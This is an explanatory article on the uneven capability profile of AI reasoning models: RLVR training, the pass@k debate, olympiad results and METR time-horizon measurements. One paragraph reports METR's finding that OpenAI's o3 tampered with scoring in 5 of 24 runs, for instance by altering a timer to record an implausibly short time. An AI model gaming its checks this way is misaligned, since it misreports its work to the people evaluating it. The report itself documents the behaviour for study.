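# The uneven abilities of AI reasoning models, 2024 to 2026

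## What an uneven capability profile is

Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, have an uneven or "jagged" capability profile. Their strengths and weaknesses differ from a person's, so a model's success on a hard task is a poor guide to how it will do on an easy one. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a standard example. In 2025 Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points, a gold-medal result, at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the best-known mathematics contest for school students. But in March 2026 the top model on a test of reading analogue clocks got only about half of them right, compared with about 90% for people.

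Later models showed the same contrast. By November 2026, AI systems were contributing to computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That month, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) reported in *Humanity's First Exam* that models from more than one company still gave wrong answers when asked how many coffee mugs in a picture had no steam rising from them.

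### Models, agents and benchmarks

A language model takes in text, and now usually images too, and produces text one small piece at a time. Its developer first trains it to predict the next piece in an enormous body of writing, then to follow instructions. A reasoning model then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it makes many attempts at a problem and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. The resulting model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers.

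Reinforcement learning requires a way to judge which of a model's attempts were good. The easiest way is to use a program that compares a number with an answer key or runs code to see whether it works. A task that a program can mark this way is a checkable task, and researchers call training on such tasks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2026) that OpenAI's o1, from late 2024, was the first demonstration of a model trained this way. He attributed most of 2025's progress to laboratories running this stage of training for much longer.

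An agent is a model that acts in many steps through tools such as a terminal, a browser or files. The software around it, called a scaffold or harness, supplies those tools along with memory and instructions, and controls when the model stops. What a model can do therefore depends on its harness. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* recounts Karpathy's view that people disagree about AI partly because they have used different systems. Some tried the free version of ChatGPT or its voice mode and remember silly mistakes, while others use the latest models inside capable harnesses.

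A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. It becomes saturated when the top scores cluster so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes the leading models. Stanford HAI notes that tests meant to stay hard for years now become saturated within months.

Measuring unevenness also requires a reference point. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, uses the human population. Because individual people are uneven too, it compares a model with the combined performance of many people. A model whose relative strengths and weaknesses matched the human ones would count as smooth, however strong or weak it was overall. Jaggedness therefore describes how a model's abilities are distributed, not whether the model is good enough for a given job.

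### Where the term came from

Researchers noticed this unevenness long before it got its current name. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec remarked that computers needed relatively little computation for high-level reasoning but a great deal for low-level perception, a pattern now known as Moravec's paradox. The first large language models were also uneven. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, could pick up complex language tasks from a few examples but was unreliable at simple arithmetic.

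The word "jagged" entered the discussion through *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group that Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues released in September 2023. About half of the consultants invented a new shoe and planned its launch, in up to 18 small tasks that ranged from brainstorming to drafting a press release. The other half worked on a business case and had to tell a chief executive which of the company's brands had the most room to grow. The spreadsheet in the case looked complete, but notes from interviews with company insiders held details that changed the answer.

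Every consultant first did a similar task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each one to work with no AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus a short course of videos and documents on prompting it. In the version of the study later published in *Organization Science*, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the shoe tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced answers that graders scored about 32% higher.

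On the business case, however, consultants did worse with AI. The right brand was recommended by 84.5% of those without AI, 70.6% of those with GPT-4, and 60% of those who had GPT-4 and had also taken the prompting course. Graders who did not know the right answer still found the AI-assisted recommendations more coherent and persuasive, even when the recommendations were wrong.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the boundary between the two kinds of task a jagged technological frontier, because tasks that look equally hard to a professional can lie on opposite sides of it. Their experiment is better evidence about people than about the frontier's shape. The team designed and pretested the tasks to fall on one side or the other, and put only one main task on the far side, so we cannot infer from the results how much of a consultant's work was beyond GPT-4. The results do show that skilled people,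 doing familiar work with money and reputation at stake, relied on the model where it misled them. GPT-4 also predates reasoning models, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues warn in the published paper that any task may move inside the frontier when a new model comes out.

Karpathy supplied the other term, *Jagged Intelligence*, as the heading of a short text he posted on 25 July 2024. He found it strange that the best models of the day could solve complex mathematics problems and still fail at what he called "very dumb problems". One model had got wrong which of 9.11 and 9.9 is larger. Others made senseless moves at tic-tac-toe, and GPT-4o counted two r's in "barrier", which has three.

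Three minutes later Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the consultant study, replied with a link to it, and Karpathy answered that he might have come across the phrase there. O'Toole (2026) reconstructs the exchange in *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, and concludes that the study probably inspired the coinage. By 2025 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was talking about "artificial jagged intelligence".

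The consultant study was about where AI helps or harms its user, while Karpathy was describing what a model can do by itself. Most later writing uses Karpathy's meaning. The difference matters because a model can fail a task alone but still help a careful person finish it, and the reverse also happens.

### Between subjects, between lengths, between attempts

People now use "jagged" for at least three patterns, and they often offer evidence for one as though it settled another.

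The most familiar kind of unevenness is between subjects. The olympiad and the clocks are examples, as are differences between professions. Stanford HAI gives scores from 60% to 90% across evaluations in tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and law. Raw percentages are hard to compare, though, since a model may score lower in law only because the law test is harder. The jaggedness index that Morris and colleagues propose therefore expresses every score relative to human performance before measuring the spread.

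A model can also be uneven between short and long tasks within a single subject. It may write a correct function in a minute and still fail to build a working application that would take a programmer several days. Part of the reason is that small error rates compound. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and one mistake ruins the whole job, it will finish a job of 100 steps only about 37% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, and real mistakes are not independent of one another. Still, a model can fail at a long task without being particularly weak at any step. Long tasks also bring their own difficulties, such as losing track of a constraint that the user set at the start.

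Unevenness between repeated attempts at the same task is the easiest pattern to overlook. Models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same model can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. An average score doesn't show this. For example, two models could both score 90% if Model A always gets the same nine in ten questions right and always fails the tenth, while Model B has a one-in-ten chance of failing any question. If a test requires four correct answers in a row to each question, Model A still passes 90% of the questions, but Model B passes only about 66%. Users could learn Model A's weak spot and work around it, but they couldn't do this with Model B. The five best models that Kelly and colleagues tested in November 2026 answered 96% to 98% of easy questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeats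 and close variants.

Confusing the three leads to bad diagnoses. Stanford HAI reports that agents fail roughly one in three attempts on structured benchmarks. About a third of the tasks may require something the agents cannot do at all, such as reading a cluttered screen. The agents could also be failing mostly on the longest tasks, or they could be capable of nearly every task but make occasional mistakes. The overall failure rate is consistent with all of these explanations, and each calls for a different remedy.

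### Stable, shrinking, or produced

Whether the unevenness will last is a separate question, and there are three main answers to it.

If the uneven profile is stable, it comes from something these systems share, in their design or in how they learn, and it will outlast any particular weakness. Morris and colleagues lean this way when they call jaggedness a structural property of current architectures and of the way developers scale them up. If they are right, later models should improve almost everywhere, but the gap between their best and worst abilities, measured against people, should stay about as wide. Laboratories would fix the weaknesses they know about, and testers would keep finding new ones with no more effort than before.

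If the unevenness is shrinking, low scores should rise faster than high ones. Clock reading has moved in that direction since the benchmark's first results, in which the best model scored 13.3%, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*, but one skill is little evidence of a general trend. A better test is whether people who write new sets of easy questions have to search harder, with each generation of models, for ones that the models fail. A narrowing spread on existing benchmarks is weaker evidence because of saturation. A model that already scores close to 100% in mathematics can't improve much further on that benchmark, so the gap between its high and low scores closes regardless of what happens to the underlying abilities.

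A third answer is that the unevenness comes from human choices about what to train for and how to test. Karpathy argues for the training explanation in his review of 2025, writing that models "spike" around subjects that allow automatic checking. This predicts that a weakness will disappear soon after a laboratory builds training tasks for it, that neighbouring skills will barely improve, and that abilities a program cannot easily mark will lag. On the testing explanation, the model already has the ability but a poor set-up hides it, so the same model should do much better without further training once it has suitable tools, clearer instructions or more time to think. Both explanations can be true, but better testing, unlike new training, changes only what we know about a model and not the model itself.

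These answers overlap, despite their different labels. If a laboratory trained on every weakness as soon as it was published, the unevenness would appear to shrink on all the published tests, even if the general pattern had not changed. The most informative evidence is therefore performance on simple tasks that no laboratory has had a reason to train for. This evidence is also the hardest to collect, because a benchmark that makes such a task known gives laboratories a reason to train for it.

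The order in which abilities arrive matters to people who hope to hand AI safety research to AI systems. This research aims to make such systems behave as their developers intend, and to detect when they do not. The hope depends on models becoming good at this work before they become dangerous, or at least no later. Much of the work of making models more capable produces a number that a computer can check, such as a benchmark score or a program's running time. A large part of safety research has no such number, because somebody must judge whether a reassuring result means that a model is safe or only that the test missed something. If models become strong first where results are easy to check, they could speed up the building of more powerful systems well before anyone can rely on them for that judgement. Models could plausibly help early with the safety work that is checkable, such as searching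 code for security flaws. For the rest, the consultants' business case gives reason for concern, because wrong recommendations were more persuasive when a model had helped to write them.

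## Reasoning training lifts mathematics and code first, September 2024 to July 2025

OpenAI announced o1 and released an early version, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compared these models with GPT-4o, the company's general-purpose model at the time, and some of the largest gains came on tests with an answer key. GPT-4o solved about 12% of the problems on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. In simulated contests on the programming site Codeforces, GPT-4o ranked in the 11th percentile of human competitors and o1 in the 89th.

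The gains varied widely even within science. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions, o1 beat GPT-4o by 33 points in physics (92.8% against 59.5%), by about 25 in chemistry and by only 8 in biology. A plausible reason, which OpenAI did not test, is that physics questions more often require a series of calculations, which a long chain of thought helps with, while biology questions depend more on knowing a fact.

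OpenAI also asked human trainers to choose between o1-preview's and GPT-4o's anonymised responses to difficult, open-ended requests. The trainers preferred o1-preview by a wide margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some natural-language tasks. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, a DeepLearning.AI news item, names "personal writing" as one category where they preferred GPT-4o. The comparison covered only the preview, and such preferences partly reflect style. Still, the new training had made a model much better at some tasks and apparently no better at others.

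### How the training works

OpenAI gave few details of its method. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its full method in January 2025 in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). In its first experiment, R1-Zero, DeepSeek started with a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and trained it using only reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).

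Each round starts with a problem whose answer is known. The model generates a group of answers, which differ because generation is partly random, and a program grades each one. In mathematics, the model has to put its final result in a fixed place, such as a box, so the program can find it. R1-Zero also received a small extra reward for separating its reasoning from its answer in the required format.

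The next step is to compute each answer's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, G is the number of answers in the group, and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose the model writes four answers and only one is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The right answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong answer has −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. If three of the four had been right, each right answer would have had an advantage of only 0.58, so a right answer changes the model more when right answers are rare.

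Finally, the algorithm updates the model to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. To keep the change small, it limits how much it can gain from shifting the probability of any one answer and penalizes drifting too far from a reference copy of the model. The cycle then repeats for thousands of steps.

If all four answers are wrong, or all four are right, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that problem. With GRPO, the model can therefore learn only from problems it already solves some of the time. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* that every piece of text in an answer receives the same advantage, so a lucky guess at the end of a bad argument is rewarded as much as a sound derivation.

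R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. It reached 86.7% when researchers took the most common of 64 answers to each problem. The model's responses grew from hundreds of tokens (the small pieces of text that a model produces) to thousands. It began to go back over earlier steps and try other approaches, although DeepSeek had given it no worked examples of this.

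DeepSeek marked answers with simple rules instead of a second neural network, because a model under heavy training may learn to get high marks from such a network without solving the problem. This made the training more robust but limited it to subjects where simple rules can mark the answers.

### Where R1 gained and where it did not

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. For R1, the model offered to users, DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples and then ran the reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to produce about 600,000 correct reasoning samples, added about 200,000 samples of writing, factual questions and other material, and retrained the base model on all of them. A last round of reinforcement learning combined the automatic checks with models trained to predict what people prefer.

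DeepSeek-V3 is a conventional chat model built on the same base as DeepSeek-R1, so comparing the two shows roughly what the reasoning training changed. The figures come from the paper *DeepSeek-R1*.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (self-contained programming problems) | 36.2% | 65.9% |
| Codeforces (percentile among human competitors) | 58.7 | 96.3 |
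| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 24.9% | 30.1% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests, win rate) | 70.0% | 87.6% |
| IF-Eval (following format instructions) | 86.1% | 83.3% |

In the programming rows, R1 improved by almost 30 points on self-contained problems but by only 7 on repairs to real software, even though a program can check both. DeepSeek attributed the smaller gain to having done little reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks, because their tests take a long time to run and slow down training. It expected later versions to improve with more of this training.

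R1 also gained a lot on AlpacaEval, even though its open-ended requests have no answer key. However, another language model, GPT-4 Turbo, judged the responses, and R1's last training stage rewarded the kind of response people prefer, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from better reasoning.

DeepSeek also reported that R1 was worse than V3 at function calling (requests to outside software in a fixed format), conversations over several turns, complex role-play, and output in JSON, a standard data format. Agents need several of these skills to work through tools, so a model could rank near the top of a programming contest and still be awkward to use in a larger system. R1 was also sensitive to the wording of prompts, and giving it a few worked examples, which often helps other models, consistently lowered its performance.

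### o3: higher scores, more invented facts

OpenAI previewed o3 in December 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports its results on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, designs the puzzles to be easy for people and hard for machines. GPT-4o had scored 5%. The o3 preview scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024 samples and about 172 times as much computing. Paying a person to solve a puzzle costs about $5. ARC Prize later estimated that the o3 preview cost $26 a puzzle at the first setting and $4,560 at the second.

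The preview still failed about 9% of the public puzzles at the highest setting, including some that people find easy. OpenAI had trained it on three-quarters of the public training set. ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare, so it couldn't tell how much of the jump came from the training.

The o3 that customers received in April 2025 was a different model. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), it scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at its low setting and 53% at medium, and under 3% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor then a month old. OpenAI confirmed that the released model had less computing time, was not trained directly on the puzzles, and was further tuned for chat. Because all three changed at once, the drop cannot be attributed to any one of them.

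Scores also rose on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems compiled by the research group Epoch AI. In December 2024 OpenAI reported that o3 had solved about 25% of them, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 in April 2025 and found that it solved about 10%, on a somewhat different set of problems and probably with less computing power.

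OpenAI's o3 hallucinated, or made up answers, about twice as often as its predecessor, o1, on PersonQA, OpenAI's test of publicly available facts about people. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reports hallucination rates of 0.33 for o3 and 0.16 for o1. It also reports that o3 gave more right answers, 0.59 against 0.47. OpenAI observed that o3 made more claims overall, both true and false, and called for more research into the cause.

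If both rates are shares of all the questions, o1 made no claim on about 37% of them and o3 on about 8%. Of the questions each model did answer, o1 got about 75% right and o3 about 64%. Rewards of the kind DeepSeek described could encourage guessing, because a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, while a guess sometimes earns one. Nobody has shown that such rewards caused o3's results, though, and on SimpleQA the gap in hallucination rate was much smaller (0.51 for o3 against 0.44 for o1).

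Automatic checks can also fail because the model tampers with them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, asked o3 to make a piece of graphics-chip code run faster. In 5 of 24 runs, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring, for instance by altering the timer so that it recorded an implausibly short time. Across all its tasks, METR detected such attempts in roughly 1% of runs.

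### Does the training add ability?

By spring 2025 this training had clearly raised scores, but researchers disagreed about whether it gave models new abilities or only made them use existing ones more reliably. If it only makes existing abilities more reliable, a laboratory can't use it to reduce unevenness on tasks where the base model never succeeds.

The dispute began with Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They used a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. For a problem that a model solves with probability p on each independent attempt,

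pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. For example, a base model might have this 1% chance on each of two problems, and training might raise the first to 80% and lower the second to zero. The average chance of success on a single attempt (pass@1) then rises from 1% to 40%, while the average chance of at least one success in 256 attempts (pass@256) falls from 92% to 50%. The trained model is far more useful, even though it can no longer solve the second problem.

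Yue and colleagues found this pattern on real benchmarks. They compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, before and after reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when k was small, but the base models matched and then surpassed them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily declined.

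Distillation, which trains a small model on the written reasoning of a stronger one, instead raised the whole curve above the base model's. DeepSeek's results are consistent with this. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 47.0% on AIME after large-scale reinforcement learning, while the same base model scored 72.6% after training on R1's outputs. Small models, at least, learned new methods more readily from a stronger model's reasoning than from reinforcement learning.

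One objection is that many of the base model's late successes are lucky. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model that tries hundreds of times may reach the right one through bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes counting a correct answer only when the reasoning is also sound, and reports that base models frequently reach right answers through flawed steps. Yue and colleagues had already checked for this by reading the base model's reasoning on the hardest GSM8K problems (school-level arithmetic) that it could solve. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and for 5 of 6 hard AIME problems. These samples are small, but the programming results support them, because code is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by accident. Guessing probably inflates the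 base models' mathematics scores without explaining the whole pattern.

Others replied that the training had been too short and too narrow. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for about 16,000 GPU-hours on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. Its single-try scores rose by 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on code and 54.8% on logic puzzles, many of which were now included in the training data. This fits the idea that models improve in weak areas once a laboratory builds training tasks for them. But both sides expect single-try gains, so these results cannot settle the dispute.

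Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested models from this NVIDIA series in *The Invisible Leash?*, with up to thousands of attempts per question. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, the trained model was right 96% of the time on one try, against 12% for the model it started from. With 2,048 tries, both reached 100%. Across about 3,400 questions, longer training enabled the second version of the trained model to solve 48 that its starting model never did, but it never solved 175 that the starting model had solved at least once. The starting model had already learned from R1's reasoning through distillation.

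Two later papers tried to explain why the studies disagree, and they reached opposing conclusions. Yao and colleagues argue that training has two stages. At first the model mostly samples approaches it already favours, so these become more likely, while a better but rarer approach is seldom tried. Once the favoured approaches are close to their maximum probability, they can't gain much more, and occasional successes with the rarer one begin to make it more likely. On this account, longer training helps. But their mathematics mainly covers the choice of a single token, which is much simpler than a page of reasoning.

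In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes through one set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. They point out that a model that solves a problem once in eight tries is already almost certain to solve it in 256. More practice on that problem cannot widen the range of problems the model can solve, but it still reduces the variety of its answers. When they trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight tries, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. They scored wrong answers −1 instead of 0, so training could steer the model away from answers it had tried even when all eight were wrong.

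These results probably differ because the choice of problems matters more than the length of training. NVIDIA used a wide mix of tasks and periodically reset the reference copy of the model, while Chen and colleagues repeated one narrow set of problems. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, similarly concludes that training improves selection where the base model already succeeds and may produce new behaviour near the limit of its ability. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) stresses that standard training has no successful attempt to reinforce on problems far beyond that limit.

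There is some direct evidence that reasoning training can extend the range of problems a model can solve. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) trained a model to navigate mazes shown as images. On mazes with two turns, the base model had no successes in up to 512 attempts, while the trained model succeeded about 10% of the time. The paper concludes that the base model contained no valid solutions at all, but the data don't establish this, because 512 failures on any single maze are still compatible with a success rate of around half a percent.

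Part of the disagreement is over the definition of "capability expansion". *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reserves the term for cases where the trained model solves a problem that the base model cannot solve with any number of attempts. Almost nothing could meet that definition if it were taken literally, because a language model assigns at least a tiny probability to nearly every possible text, including the correct proof of a theorem. Wu and colleagues therefore compare models at a fixed number of attempts. By that standard, a model whose success rate rises from one in a billion to one in two has gained a new ability for practical purposes, even if the base model could in principle have produced the same answer.

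These experiments also used small models and modest amounts of computing. Yue and colleagues left open whether larger-scale training would overtake the base model, and the AI proofs of long-open problems in 2026 make it hard to believe that the limit they found is firm for the largest systems. For the models of 2025, though, most of the evidence favours a middle position, that training mainly made occasional successes dependable and that where it did so depended on which problems the laboratory supplied.

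### From final answers to written proofs

Contests such as AIME require only numerical answers, but the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which students qualify for partly through AIME, requires complete proofs. Human graders deduct marks for gaps in the argument, so USAMO was a good test of whether models trained on final answers had also learned to argue soundly.

In spring 2025, leading reasoning models still did poorly at writing mathematical proofs. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave them the six problems of that year's USAMO soon after the contest, before the solutions could enter any training data, and had experts grade the proofs. The first models they tested, including R1, all averaged less than 5% of the marks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released at about the same time, earned roughly a quarter. The failed proofs often skipped a crucial step or generalised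 from a few small cases, and the models nearly always presented them as complete.

R1's 79.8% on AIME was thus a very poor measure of its ability to write a proof. This is to be expected when the reward depends only on the final answer. Pass@k in mathematics has the same limitation, since it counts a correct answer as a success even if the argument behind it is wrong.

Four months later, at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems, scoring exactly the minimum for a gold medal. Both wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limits. The olympiad's coordinators marked Google's solutions, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's. Neither model was publicly available. The group that ran the USAMO test tried publicly available models on the same olympiad problems, and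 the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, earned about 31% of the marks, too few for a bronze medal.

The speed of the change suggests that proof-writing was not a fixed weakness of language models, but the cause is less clear. Google DeepMind said it had trained Deep Think with new reinforcement-learning techniques on theorem-proving data and given it a collection of good solutions to learn from, which fits the view that a laboratory can fix a weakness by training for it. OpenAI said its result came from general-purpose methods and more computing time, with no training specific to the olympiad. If so, training with rewards had begun to work for answers that no simple program can mark, but OpenAI did not publish how it judged the proofs during training.

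## Measuring how long a task an agent can finish, from March 2025

An olympiad problem takes a strong contestant an hour or two and can be stated in a few lines. Most paid work takes longer and depends on files, tools and earlier decisions. In March 2025 METR published a measure it called the time horizon, which compares agents by the length of the tasks they can finish.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

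For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. In one task that takes about an hour, the person works out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then writes a program to do it. The longest task takes 30 hours. A program checks and scores the result of every task.

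METR then timed professionals on the tasks. They had about five years of relevant experience on average but were new to the particular task. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which one very slow person raises less than they would an ordinary average. Failed attempts, almost half of those on the longer tasks, do not count towards the length. For 21 tasks, METR's researchers estimated the time themselves.

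Next, METR ran each agent about eight times on each task and recorded every run as a success or a failure. Finally, it fitted a logistic curve to each agent's results:

p = σ(β × (ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is how long the task takes a human, and h and β are fitted separately for each agent. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The value of β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one minute to two changes the bracket by the same amount as going from one hour to two.

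The same formula is easier to use when written as odds:

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

The best model in March 2025 was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% time horizon of 59 minutes and a β close to 1. Its odds of success on a 15-minute task were therefore 59 to 15, a success rate of 80%, so its 80% time horizon was 15 minutes. On a four-hour task its odds were 59 to 240, a success rate of about 20%.

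These minutes measure the length of the task, not how long the agent runs. An agent may finish a one-hour task in five minutes, or spend three hours on it and fail.

GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and the horizon of the best models then doubled about every seven months. A later version of the METR paper added o3, at 110 minutes, and put the doubling time at 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate but was four to six times shorter. A fivefold gap is about 2.3 doublings, so if the best model could finish tasks of a certain length half the time, it took about 16 more months before the best model could finish them 80% of the time.

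### A constant risk of failure

A sixteen-hour job can look like two eight-hour jobs in a row, so it may seem odd that an agent can do one and not the other. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord offered a simple explanation. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, however far it has already got. Statisticians call this a constant hazard rate. Success then declines in the same way as a radioactive substance:

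S(t) = 2^(−t / T50)

T50, the 50% time horizon, now acts as a half-life, so doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Agents would behave like this if every step in a long task had to succeed and they rarely recovered from mistakes.

To find the longest task that an agent can finish with probability q, we rearrange the formula:

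t = T50 × ln(q) / ln(0.5)

For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, or two working days, this gives:

- 5.2 hours at 80% reliability
- 2.4 hours at 90%
- 14 minutes at 99%
- about 83 seconds at 99.9%

An employer who needs 99% reliability could only give this agent tasks of up to 15 minutes. Each additional nine of reliability, starting with 99.9%, divides that limit by ten.

Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. It predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the measured ratio was 0.25, within the margin of error. But the people in METR's tests did not fit the curve. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours, so a constant hazard would mean a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%.

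### Two meanings of a low 80% horizon

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis. A new analysis of METR's data had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, which lets the risk of failure change during a task:

S(t) = 2^(−(t / T50)^k)

The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for people.

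In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) reached a similar result from the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon. The ratio was close to the constant-hazard value of 0.32 for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, about 0.2 from GPT-4 onwards, and 0.04 for people. Between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos, the 50% horizon grew 240-fold, from 4 minutes to 16 hours, but the ratio did not change.

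For a given 50% horizon, a lower ratio means a lower success rate on tasks shorter than the horizon and a higher success rate on longer ones. The table applies the Weibull formula to three workers who all have a 50% horizon of 16 hours and differ only in this ratio.

| Ratio of 80% to 50% horizon | k | Success on a 1-hour task | 80% horizon | Success on a 64-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 (constant hazard) | 1 | 96% | 5.2 hours | 6% |
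| 0.2 (recent models) | 0.70 | 91% | 3.2 hours | 16% |
| 0.04 (people) | 0.35 | 77% | 38 minutes | 32% |

The worker with the human ratio fails more often on tasks shorter than 16 hours and less often on longer ones. METR's human results combine people of different skill, so they don't show that a competent professional fails a quarter of one-hour jobs. Ord pointed out that such a mixture would produce a slowly declining curve even if each person had a constant chance of failing per minute of work.

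The choice of curve matters most at high reliability. With a ratio of 0.2, the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at just over two minutes rather than 14. METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, but by Ord's account its 99% horizons are about 20 times longer. We can therefore learn very little from the measurements about how long an agent can work at 99% reliability.

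Mineault and colleagues read the falling hazard as a sign that training after the initial text-prediction stage has given models part of the human ability to monitor their work and recover from errors. They say the remaining gap with humans has not closed since GPT-4. If so, this part of the uneven profile has stayed stable while overall ability has risen greatly.

But a falling hazard curve does not show that agents become less likely to fail as they work, because a mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose an agent's hazard stays constant during each task, but half of the tasks have a half-life of 1 hour and the other half a half-life of 16 hours. It would succeed on 73% of one-hour tasks. If all tasks were equally hard, that rate would imply about 8% success on eight-hour tasks (0.73 to the eighth power). With the mix, the agent would succeed on 36% of them, nearly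 all from the easier half.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of this kind can produce any METR-style curve with a ratio of 0.25 or less, including the curves of recent models. Repeated runs help distinguish the two explanations. Under a constant hazard, an agent is exactly as likely to succeed twice on one-hour tasks as to succeed once on similar two-hour tasks. In the example above, both probabilities are 58%.

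Zhao applied this comparison to METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. In an older release of the data, the results for five leading models pointed to a rising hazard. In a newer release, the results depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The method assumes that a long task behaves like a short one that continues for longer, and testing this would require giving agents the same task at several lengths.

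### Small gains per step, large gains in length

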